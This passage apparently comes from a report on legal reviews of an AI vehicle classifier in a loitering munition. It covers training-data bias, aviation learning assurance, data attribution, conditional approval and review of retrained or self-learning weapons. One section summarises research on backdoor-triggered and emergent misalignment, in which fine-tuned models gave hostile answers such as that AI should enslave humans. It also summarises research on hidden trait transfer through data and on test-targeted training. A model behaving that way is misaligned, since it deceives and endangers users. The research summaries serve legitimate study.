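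A missing vehicle type is easier to spot. Suppose 12 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the farmland where the army plans to fight are tractors towing water tanks, and the datasheet lists none. The classifier might label that long metal shape "armoured vehicle". If it did so for one in five of these tractors, those errors alone would affect 2.4 per cent of civilian vehicles (0.12 × 0.2), almost five times the manufacturer's figure of one in 200. Trials on a range with no tractors would not reveal this weakness, but a reviewer can predict it from the datasheet before anyone flies a trial.

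Some evidence supports predictions of this kind. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested several commercial recognition services on photographs of household objects from around the world. The services were roughly 10 per cent less accurate on objects from the poorest homes than on those from the richest. Some services labelled bars of soap in a Nepalese home as food. The companies had not published their training images, but the images in popular public datasets came mostly from Europe and North America.

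A gap in the data doesn't guarantee a failure, since a classifier trained on lorries may also work well on tractors. Testers can use the datasheet to decide where to look first, which matters when they can run only a few thousand passes.

| What the record shows | Possible weakness | First check |
|---|---|---|
| No tractors with water tanks | Attacks on farm vehicles | Passes over several different tractors with tanks |
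| Nearly all armoured vehicles on sand | Attacks on civilian vehicles that leave the road | The same vehicles on sand and on tarmac |
| Every picture taken around noon | Errors caused by long shadows | Passes at dawn and dusk |
| One contractor supplied all the labels | The same labelling mistake many times over | Experts relabel a random sample |

Labels need as much attention as pictures. Suppose experts relabel 500 of the lorry pictures and find that the contractor mislabelled 10 as armoured vehicles. If the mistakes are random, the network will probably learn to ignore most of them. But if all 10 show fuel tankers, the full set may contain about 200 mislabelled tanker pictures, and the network may have learned that fuel tankers are armoured vehicles.

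SIPRI's 2025 report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, defines bias as an unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against groups of people. According to the report, bias can come from society, from developers' choices about data and design, or from the way people use a system. Although the munition searches for vehicles rather than people, a classifier that misidentifies tractors with water tanks exposes farmers to more danger than townspeople.

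At a workshop for the report, 15 experts discussed hypothetical loitering munitions that attacked weapons stores and temporary command centres. The munitions recognised these buildings by features such as shape, layout and materials. Participants warned that the munitions could misidentify buildings if developers overlooked regional building styles. They thought the risk was greater for command centres, because a command centre is defined by what people do there, and a system might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

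Decision-support systems often rely on proxies, indirect signs of something that is hard to measure. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers may also use them heavily. Bruun and Bo's full report adds that a system that estimates the number of civilians present from phone activity may overlook people without phones, so a commander who relies on it will underestimate the harm an attack would cause.

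The report recommends using weapons reviews to check whether datasets represent the intended environment. This may be difficult even for a willing developer. Biometric Update's *Transparent warfare* quotes UNIDIR researchers as saying that relevant military data is hard to find or create. Populations also change during a war. According to SIPRI, people with disabilities have made up as much as 30 per cent of a population during conflict, compared with about 16 per cent in peacetime. Collecting more representative data can also mean more surveillance of local people, although some methods, such as photographing tractors from the air, are less intrusive than others, such as recording phone calls.

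Documentation helps least with gaps that nobody thinks to list. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a company's 2020 video demonstration of software meant to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. A datasheet listing only vehicles might have prompted a reviewer to ask about people, but probably not about trees.

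### Aviation's rules for building a learned component

Civil aviation regulators want developers to justify how they built a learned component as well as how it performed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft, proposed "learning assurance" for this purpose. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency thought the main challenge was to guarantee that a system trained on sampled data would perform adequately on operational data it was not trained on.

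Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. On the way down they break the requirements into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each, and on the way up they test the result against each level. A learned model doesn't fit this scheme, because no requirement leads to a particular weight. EASA's version is a W, with extra steps in the middle for data and training. Applied to the munition's classifier, the process would go roughly like this:

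1. State the conditions in which the classifier must work, and how well.
2. Collect and label pictures that cover those conditions, and set some aside for the final test.
3. Choose the network's design and training procedure, record the reasons, and train it.
4. Test the trained network on the pictures set aside, and on degraded and unusual ones.
5. Convert it to run on the drone's processor, and check that its behaviour hasn't changed.
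6. Have independent people verify the data, the training and the results against the original requirements.

Each step has to be traceable to the others. If the stated conditions include dusk, an auditor should find dusk in the data specification, the training images and the tests. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

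Learning assurance still exists mostly as guidance and draft rules. EASA published its first proposed specifications on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving towards those aviation-specific rules.

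The munition would belong in a higher EASA category, advanced automation, in which a system may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) explored that category in draft guidance released in June and took comments until 12 August, so its advice is least settled for the systems that most resemble autonomous weapons.

Developers may also struggle to meet EASA's objectives. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) notes criticism that some of them can be checked only by experiment and that others are impossible to verify. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, acknowledges that some areas need further research to find efficient and practicable ways to comply.

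EASA has no authority over military aircraft, but a defence ministry could copy the process. It begins by stating the operating conditions, which a weapons reviewer needs anyway, and it forces developers to find problems while they can still fix them. Afina and Mannsperger compare this to bridge building, where engineers apply sound principles throughout construction instead of waiting until the end to find out whether the bridge will stand.

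EASA would match the effort to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A tool might need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Nobody can verify the munition's labels after launch, so its classifier would need the most demanding treatment. A ministry might argue that software that proposes targets is exempt because analysts check every proposal. The reviewer should accept that argument only if the analysts have other sources and enough time to use them.

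The process would need changes for military use. The munition's developer has to plan for an enemy who paints lorries to disguise them, while an airline can assume that nobody is disguising the runway. Aviation rules also can't determine how many wrong attacks the law of distinction would allow. And if the ministry buys a finished classifier, it can't change how it was built and can only check the records that the manufacturer happened to keep.

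Good training records are weaker evidence than they may appear, because a careful developer can follow every step and still produce a classifier that relies on sand in the images. As with inspections of a network's internals, there seem to be no published data on field failures that would justify running fewer trials when the records are good.

### Tracing a mistake to particular pictures

Data attribution means estimating which training pictures caused a particular output, such as a mistake. The direct method is to remove one picture, retrain the network from scratch and see whether the mistake disappears. Testing each of 20,000 pictures this way would take 20,000 training runs, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

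One shortcut, called TracIn, uses the small steps that make up training to estimate how much each training picture contributed to an error. Garima Pruthi and colleagues at Google published it in 2020. Suppose a network with only two weights mislabels a bus as an armoured vehicle. The bus's "armoured vehicle" score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. If training on a picture of a tank on sand moved the weights by (0.02, 0.01), it raised the bus's score by about 0.07 (3 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01). If training on a picture of another bus moved them by (−0.01, 0.02), it lowered the score by about 0.01. Engineers can add up these effects at several points in training and rank all the pictures by their totals.

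Influence functions go further by estimating where the weights would have settled without the picture. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017:

rise in error on the bus if the picture is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(bus)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(picture)

Here *n* is the number of training pictures, each *g* lists the slope of the error for every weight, and *H* is a table of how those slopes change as the weights change. A negative result means removing the picture would reduce the error. For a network with 5 million weights, *H* has 25 trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it.

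Researchers check the estimates by retraining some networks without the pictures in question. For a small image network, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes, where 1 would be perfect. Accurate estimates proved harder to get for deeper networks, as Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in their 2021 study, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote that estimates from existing methods often correlated only weakly with the actual changes in large-scale settings.

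Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, is nearly as accurate as possible in their tests. It works backwards through the whole training run, so engineers must be able to replay that run exactly. They can't if the developer has thrown away the order of the pictures or the random starting weights. A buyer could require the manufacturer to keep both, at almost no cost.

For the munition, attribution is useful once testers have found a mistake, but it can't list the mistakes the classifier has yet to make. If the pictures that most influenced the bus's wrong label nearly all show tanks on sand, the manufacturer can add buses on sand, retrain, and measure whether the error rate falls. Removing a single picture would achieve little, because thousands of others reinforce the same association. Anthropic researchers applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023,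 but they could search only a sample of the training text, so they might have missed an influential passage.

### Saved checkpoints and sudden changes

Developers often save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training. Anyone who has the checkpoints can run the same test on each and see when an ability appeared. For a classifier with 5 million weights at four bytes each, 100 checkpoints take up only about two gigabytes.

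Suppose engineers test each checkpoint on 1,000 pictures of lorries on sand. Halfway through training, the classifier labels 4 per cent of them as armoured. By the end, it labels 12 per cent as armoured, even though its overall error rate has kept falling. Late training has apparently made the classifier rely more on the type of ground. The manufacturer might choose the earlier checkpoint, but testers would then have to run the trials on it.

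Some abilities appear abruptly during training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic problems. One network was nearly perfect on its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on new ones. A developer who stopped at 10,000 steps would have had a network that had memorised its examples, and would have seen little sign in the training error that more training would produce a better solution.

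Other jumps come from the way people measure performance. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, and training gradually raises the success rate for each step from 80 to 90 and then 99 per cent, the success rate for the whole task rises from 11 to 35 and then 90 per cent, which looks much more sudden. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in language models' abilities were of this kind, and produced similar apparent jumps in image networks by changing the measure. Before worrying about an abrupt change in the munition's classifier, a reviewer should ask for its scores as well as its final labels.

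### Measuring complexity with the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, can help detect changes that an error curve may hide. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the set of acceptable nearby weights shrinks as the error limit falls.

Take the volume of nearby settings whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the trained network's error. As ε shrinks, that volume behaves roughly like

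*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ

where *c* is a constant. Suppose a network has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its error is *x*² + *y*². The acceptable settings form a circle with area πε, so λ is 1. If the error is just *x*², then *y* doesn't matter, and the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Cutting the tolerance to a hundredth of its value shrinks the circle to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. In these simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that matter. In real networks the weights interact, and λ can take other values, but a lower λ still means a simpler solution.

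Nobody can measure that volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead sample settings close to the trained one, favouring those with low error, and calculate

estimated λ = (*n* / ln *n*) × (average error of the samples − error of the trained network)

With 100,000 training pictures, *n*/ln *n* is about 8,690, so if the samples' average error is 0.01 higher, the estimate is about 87. The estimate also depends on the researchers' sampling settings, so a reviewer should compare only estimates made with the same settings.

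In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ while training a language model with about 3 million weights, and used its changes to divide training into stages. The model first learned which words commonly follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later how to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text. These stages were not clear from the error curve alone.

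Researchers have since estimated λ for much larger models. Einar Urdshals and colleagues (2025) studied language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that λ closely tracked how far engineers could compress them before performance suffered. Edmund Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for an image classifier with about 11 million weights, so the method can be used on a network the size of the munition's.

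*Patterning* (2026), by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, reports the result closest to a reviewer's problem. They trained small networks to check whether brackets balance, a task that different algorithms can perform perfectly on the training data. They could influence which algorithm a network learned by changing the weight given to different examples. The munition could likewise learn to rely on turrets or on sand, since either clue may work on the training pictures. But bracket-matching is far simpler than recognising vehicles, and engineers can already use the cruder remedy of adding pictures of lorries on sand.

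A value of λ by itself wouldn't help a lawyer. It doesn't show which clue a network uses, and a simple solution may rely on the wrong clue, such as the colour of the ground. No one has yet shown that λ predicts which classifiers will fail in the field. For now, a sudden change in λ is best treated as a reason to test the checkpoints before and after it.

### Whether knowing the training predicts the behaviour

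Experiments on language models show that predictions based on training data can be badly wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

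The researchers then changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The code in the answers was the same, but the trained model no longer gave hostile answers. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request, and it also gave hostile answers only when the trigger appeared. Someone who inspected the data could have found the flaws in the code, but would have found it much harder to foresee that they would affect answers about unrelated subjects, or that giving a reason for the request would prevent this.

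Data can also have effects that no inspector could find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Numbers from a model trained to misbehave passed on some of its misbehaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different originals.

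Training can also spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. When the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not. A reviewer should therefore ask a vendor whether its training data resembled the acceptance test.

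Training on a narrow task can have broad effects, while training on cases that resemble a test may improve little beyond the score on that test. No reliable rule predicts which will happen. If a ministry gives a language model extra training on old intelligence reports, its testers should also check how the model handles unrelated tasks.

These experiments mostly concern language models, and much of the behaviour they revealed has no equivalent in the munition. A classifier that can only choose between "armoured vehicle", "lorry" and "other" can't give hostile advice, and it has no general character that training on bad code could change. Its training is more likely to cause errors through accidental associations, such as the one with sand, and a careful count of the pictures can reveal many of those.

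Subliminal learning is the exception, because Cloud and colleagues also produced it in a small image classifier. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, with the same starting weights, to copy some extra, meaningless outputs of the first on pictures of random noise. The second network recognised more than half of real digits, compared with the one in ten expected from guessing, although its training had included neither digits nor their labels.

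That could matter for the munition, because developers often start from a ready-made network and use an existing model to label new pictures. If the labelling model was built from the same starting network, it might pass on some of its weaknesses through labels that look correct. The digit experiment used numerical outputs, which carry more information than plain labels, so the effect may be much weaker in practice. The datasheet should still name the starting network and any model that supplied labels, since nobody could discover the connection from the pictures.

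## Conditions attached to approval, and review after changes

Even with good trials, an inspection of the network and complete training records, a reviewer won't know everything the munition's classifier might do. But Article 36 covers weapons whose use would be unlawful in "some" circumstances as well as in all, so the reviewer can approve the weapon on the condition that the army uses it only where the evidence is good. The Australian reviewers' guide, quoted by Buchan, for instance, lets them find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

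### Approving a weapon that nobody fully understands

Buchan gives the example of an armed vehicle that becomes much less accurate at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Even if testers never learn whether vibration, rain on the lens or gaps in the training images cause the errors, the reviewer can still approve the vehicle for slow patrols on firm ground in clear weather. Buchan would give commanders a checklist to keep it within those conditions.

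A checklist used in practice would need numerical limits. If the vehicle did well at 10 and 20 km/h and badly at 60, the speed limit should be 20 km/h, because it is unknown where between 20 and 60 accuracy drops sharply. The checklist should also require all the conditions to be met at the same time, since these trials don't show how the vehicle performs at low speed in heavy rain.

Sanders and Copeland give the example of a drone that recognises a military objective well enough from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres if smoke or cloud obscures it. The reviewer could allow both distances and rely on someone, or on the drone, to notice the smoke or cloud. A limit of 30 metres in all conditions would be safer but would expose the drone to more enemy fire.

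Other conditions concern the target. Buchan would allow autonomous incendiary weapons to attack structures and vehicles only when nobody is present, because the rule against unnecessary suffering protects people, not equipment. The legal reasoning is sound, but the weapon or its operator would have to establish that a vehicle is empty, which may be harder than recognising the vehicle.

Some conditions are only instructions to commanders to be careful. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, a system that Israel has used to track people to their homes, where an attack is likely to endanger others. Buchan thinks reviewers must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful assessment before each attack, and tell them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition. Commanders already have those duties under the rules on attacks. The warning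 may help them, but it doesn't restrict the system as a speed limit would.

### Limits in use or under discussion

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained most of the limits states have discussed for autonomous weapons. It would have had states restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or get input from an operator.

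| Limit | Possible order for the munition | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that are military by nature | Attack armoured vehicles only | The classifier's ability to recognise them |
| Area | Stay inside a stated square of open desert | Navigation that withstands jamming |
| Duration | Search for 10 minutes instead of 40 | Civilian traffic staying roughly as it was at launch |
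| Number of attacks | Send no more than four munitions into the square | An accurate count across all units |
| Human supervision | An operator confirms each target | Time, a clear picture and a working radio link |
| Deactivation | Abort on command, and self-destruct if no target appears | A command that arrives before the dive ends |

The ban on attacking people or buildings reduces the number of judgements the classifier has to make. The limits on area, duration and number of attacks don't change its error rate, but they give it fewer chances to make an error. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and two pass under the camera each minute. If the munition finds no tank, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 18 per cent in 10 minutes (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 55 per cent in 40 minutes (1 − 0.99⁸⁰).

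The December draft said states should ensure that forces can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" give it a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A reviewer should ask for both, because a self-destruct timer deals with a drone that finds no target but doesn't let an operator stop one they can see diving towards a bus.

### How the mix of vehicles changes the result

A condition on where the army may use the munition can matter more than a large improvement in the classifier. Suppose the army's own trials show that the classifier flags 95 per cent of tanks, which is better than the manufacturer reported, and 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, which is worse. If the munitions attack everything they flag, then

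share of attacks that hit tanks = (0.95 × tanks) ÷ (0.95 × tanks + 0.01 × civilian vehicles)

| Civilian vehicles per tank | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of attacks that hit tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 49% |

Only the place has changed, as in the earlier comparison of farmland and desert. A reviewer can also use the formula to calculate how many civilian vehicles per tank are acceptable. For at least 95 per cent of attacks to hit tanks, there must be no more than five.

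Engineers could instead try to raise the 49 per cent to 91 per cent by improving the classifier, but that would take much more work than keeping the munition off busy roads. They would have to cut the classifier's error rate on civilian vehicles elevenfold, to about 0.09 per cent, and by the 3/*n* rule testers would need about 3,300 error-free passes to support that figure.

Human supervision can also raise the share of attacks that are on tanks, but the increase depends on how many mistaken attacks the operator stops. With 99 civilian vehicles per tank, an operator who stops half of the attacks on civilian vehicles and none of those on tanks raises the share from 49 to 66 per cent. If the operator stops only a tenth of the attacks on civilian vehicles, the share rises to 52 per cent.

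### When a condition fails to protect anyone

A limit protects civilians only if the reviewer knows where to set it, troops can tell when they have reached it, and they respect it. The main objection to conditional approval is that all three are difficult in combat.

A limit of five civilian vehicles per tank is easy to calculate but nearly impossible to apply, because the ratio can change quickly and the commander can't observe it precisely. For example, intelligence at dawn might suggest nine civilian vehicles per tank, and the commander might accept that 91 per cent of attacks would hit tanks. If refugees fill the road by noon and the ratio rises to 99 to one, half the attacks would hit civilians, but the commander would at best see that the road is crowded. The enemy can also cause this change deliberately by driving tanks into traffic.

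A reviewer can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that people or instruments can observe. "Launch only where there is no public road within five kilometres" is cruder than a ratio, but an officer can check it on a map. The munition could also count every vehicle it detects and abort the mission if there are more than a few. Counting vehicles is easier than classifying them, though the army would have to accept that a large tank column might trigger the abort.

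Operators may also trust the system too much, a tendency called automation bias. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews' role was to supervise the system, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. An operator who has watched the munition choose correctly 50 times in the desert may well approve its next choice, near a town, without looking closely.

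Where possible, engineers should build the limit into the weapon. A speed governor can hold Buchan's vehicle to 20 km/h, and a programmed boundary can keep the munition inside its square. A condition such as "good weather" is harder to enforce. Commanders under attack will want an override for any limit. If they get one, the weapon should record each use so that the reviewer can check whether troops are following the conditions.

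The people who launch the weapon also need to know the conditions. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know which operating conditions, command arrangements and threats the reviewer had considered. That information would help them recognise when a new use needs another review.

### When a modified weapon counts as new

Conditions apply to the version that reviewers assessed, but manufacturers keep changing their software. Lawand's guide for the ICRC treats a weapon as new if someone modifies it "in a way that alters its function", or if it has passed a review and "is subsequently modified". Taken literally, the second phrase could include changes that don't affect function, such as new paint. Britain's 2016 policy calls for further review after any change in a system's "use or capability", so using a desert munition on farmland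 should also prompt a review, even if the munition itself is unchanged.

Buchan prefers to test whether a change to the weapon is material. Under this test, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan would also require a review when the state's legal obligations change, for instance because it joins a new treaty, even if the weapon stays the same.

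The December 2025 draft called for review of changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. States in Geneva argued over the word "significant", and in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked for its removal. Almost any retraining would then have needed review, while a change with no impact on targeting or effects, such as a lighter casing, would still have been exempt.

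By September the dispute was over the word "substantial". According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about it. Britain proposed "material impact" because reviewers already know the materiality standard, and Mozambique also thought "material" would be clearer. Utrecht University and its partner institute wanted states to check "continued" compliance with international law as a whole, not only international humanitarian law. A second transcript shows that the chair adopted "material" throughout the revised draft, explaining that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

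Britain had won the argument over the word, but the report the group adopted the next day omitted the provision on modifications, according to Hankyoreh 21. Restoring it will be difficult. States agreed in November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so a single state can block the provision again.

A reviewer can't determine from these adjectives what to do with a retrained classifier. Its function, finding armoured vehicles, hasn't changed, and the manufacturer may honestly describe the update as minor. Someone has to test the new version to find out whether the effect on target selection is material, and those tests are a large part of the work that a finding of "not material" was meant to avoid.

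### Why a small retraining can have wide effects

In ordinary software, an engineer can often change one rule and trace which other parts of the program use it. But a neural network uses many of the same weights to classify every picture, so a change that corrects one kind of mistake can cause another in pictures the developers weren't considering.

A classifier with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it scores each vehicle from 0 to 2 for how boxy its outline is and for how clearly it has tracks, and attacks if

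(0.5 × boxiness) + (0.8 × tracks) > 1

A tank in snow scores 1.0 for boxiness but only 0.5 for tracks, because the snow hides part of them. Its total is 0.9, so the munition does not attack it. The manufacturer retrains on winter pictures, none of which show tractors. This raises the weight on boxiness from 0.5 to 0.65 and the tank's total to 1.05, so the munition now attacks it. But the new weight also raises the total for a tractor towing a water tank, which scores 1.6 for boxiness and 0 for tracks, from 0.8 to 1.04. The munition will now attack the tractor too.

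A lower average error rate can hide such a change. If the old version mislabelled ten of 1,000 pictures and the new one mislabels eight, the manufacturer will report an improvement, even though six of those eight mistakes could involve vehicles that the old version labelled correctly. Troops who had learned how the old version behaved would then have the wrong expectations of the new one. It is also hard to predict from the new training data where the changes will appear, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

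Testers can check for changes by running both versions on the same stored pictures and examining every disagreement. This is much quicker than repeating all the flights, and it lets a reviewer reuse some of the old evidence. Suppose the original trials put the error rate below 0.5 per cent, and the two versions agree on 3,000 independent, representative pictures of civilian vehicles. By the 3/*n* rule, they disagree on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such pictures, so the new error rate should be below 0.6 per cent. Each of the two limits has 95 per cent confidence, so the combined limit has only about 90 per cent.

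A change that can only cancel attacks should need less testing. If engineers add a filter that makes the munition hold fire over snow, its chance of attacking any given civilian vehicle it flies over can't rise. The filter may still increase the overall risk to civilians, because a munition that passes up a tank keeps searching and may fly over more civilian vehicles. The reviewer could address this by requiring a shorter search.

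### Should reviews continue throughout a weapon's life?

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 requires the lifelong reviews that Australia's guide prescribes for autonomous weapons. Sanders and Copeland favour them because forces may use a weapon in surroundings that produce different data from the data in its first review, and because its technology will advance. They suggest that a legal review in the field could handle small operational changes, while adding machine learning or better contextual reasoning might need analysis at the strategic level of government.

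Buchan thinks the treaty requires less, because it applies only to "new" weapons. The text supports this reading, since study, development, acquisition and adoption all normally come before use. There is also a practical argument. Sweden's delegation handled two or three reviews a year, and a manufacturer that updates its software every month would send it 12 updates a year for a single munition. A state that had to review each update fully would probably do the reviews badly or stop updating, which could leave a known fault in place.

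Buchan's test still depends on someone discovering the material change. Developers have commercial reasons to call an update minor, and a change in how troops use the weapon may involve no update. Pump Court Chambers, a set of British barristers, advises defence manufacturers to keep version histories and change logs that show exactly what each release alters. The barristers are advertising their services, but the advice is good and would help a ministry under either reading of the treaty.

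Engineers should probably monitor the system continuously, with lawyers reviewing it again only when certain findings or changes require it. They would compare each new version with the last and check mission records for unfamiliar terrain, new decoys and breaches of the approval's conditions. The ministry would decide in advance which findings go to the lawyers, such as any rise in errors in identifying ambulances. A new legal opinion every year would add little if the model's weights, the equipment, the use and the law stayed the same.

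Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, from a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks, records some delegates' concerns that AI systems change continuously and that modifications should lead to new training and technical support for troops, as well as work for lawyers. For example, operators who trained on a version that failed in snow need to know when an update fixes that problem and whether it introduces new ones.

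### Weapons that learn in use

The munition's weights are frozen at the factory, but engineers can design a system that keeps adjusting its weights in the field. Such a system's behaviour could change after the review without anyone issuing an update. To approve it without requiring further reviews, a reviewer would have to foresee what the weapon might encounter, how each encounter might change it, and whether every resulting version would be lawful. That is hardly possible unless engineers tightly restrict what the weapon can learn.

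Vestner and Rossi describe growing support for "runtime verification", in which developers monitor the system throughout its service and correct it when it departs from its specifications. However, Article 36 reviews are supposed to prevent unlawful use. If a drone starts attacking tractors on Monday and its next review is on Friday, the reviewers can only discover the harm after it has happened.

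Periodic reviews can still be preventive if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next. The time between reviews then has to depend on how fast the weapon learns. Engineers might limit how much any weight can change in a week, and make the drone stop learning if a review is late. But limiting weight changes doesn't reliably limit harm, because in the tractor example a change of 0.15 in one weight was enough to cause wrong attacks.

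Another proposal is to distinguish between a system that gets better at its existing task and one that takes on new behaviour. A gun that learned to aim slightly ahead of a moving target would need no further review, as long as this did not increase the risk of unlawful harm, but a gun that learned to fire at targets closer to civilians would need another review. The legal scholar William Boothby makes a similar distinction, accepting a system that learns to detect civilians more reliably but not one that learns to loosen limits based on the law.

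The distinction is reasonable in principle, but someone has to verify which kind of learning has occurred. The retrained classifier also got better at its existing task, finding tanks in snow, but became more dangerous to farmers. It would be safer to decide which components may keep learning based on their function. A drone could learn to fly more steadily in wind, within speed and area limits that engineers program separately, while the classifier that selects targets stays frozen.

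Weapons that learn in the field are even harder to review when there are many of them. If 500 reusable drones each learn from their own missions, the army soon has 500 different weapons, and trials of one are weak evidence about the others. The fictional munition avoids this because it flies once, for 40 minutes at most. Its manufacturer could collect pictures from many flights, retrain at the factory, test the result and issue one new version to every unit. This is slower than learning in the field, but it gives the reviewer a fixed version to examine.

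The December 2025 draft would have addressed part of this problem by requiring states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Reaching Critical Will records some concern about the word "significantly". A rule on mission parameters also seems to leave a gap, since a classifier can change what it recognises as a tank while the order to attack tanks stays the same. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day of the talks that it understands the equivalent paragraph not to preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised.

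### Change plans agreed in advance

Makers of medical AI also want to retrain their products without seeking approval each time. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

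In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the standards that a new version must meet and how it will reach users. The changes should generally keep the product within its intended use. A plan might therefore cover adapting software that detects strokes on brain scans to another company's scanner, but not turning it into a test for tumours.

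A weapons reviewer could approve a similar plan for the munition. The plan might let the manufacturer add pictures of the same types of vehicle in new weather, but not new types of target, a different camera or learning in the field. A government laboratory would test each version on pictures the manufacturer had never seen. If errors rose above the approved limit, overall or for ambulances, the army would keep the old version. Lawyers would review the weapon again only if a change fell outside the plan. This seems compatible with both sides of the dispute over Article 36, because the state would check the weapon throughout its life and reserve full legal review for material changes.

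Repeated testing raises the chance that an unacceptable version passes by luck. Suppose the laboratory uses the usual 95 per cent standard, and the manufacturer submits 12 versions in a year, each exactly at the unacceptable error rate. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). Raising the standard to 99.5 per cent cuts that to about 6 per cent but, for an error limit of 1 per cent, increases the minimum trial from 300 error-free passes to 530. The laboratory would also need new pictures for each version.

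The medical model also depends on conditions that armies may lack. A hospital often learns later whether a patient had a stroke, while an army may never find out what was in the vehicle it destroyed. Military systems face enemies who try to make them fail, and medical scanners do not. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas a defence ministry that approves a change plan is usually also the customer waiting for the update.

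## Reviewers' access to evidence, expertise and time

A change plan for the munition would work only if a government laboratory could obtain each new version, had staff who knew how to test it, and had enough time to do so. Many defence ministries would struggle to meet at least one of these conditions, even with a sound testing method.

### What companies hold and why they keep it

Much of the evidence that the munition's reviewer needs belongs to the manufacturer. This evidence may include "extensive amounts of performance data", according to a 2024 report by Goussac, Liivoja and others that the Lieber Institute post quotes. The post lists contractual and proprietary issues among the barriers to sharing it.

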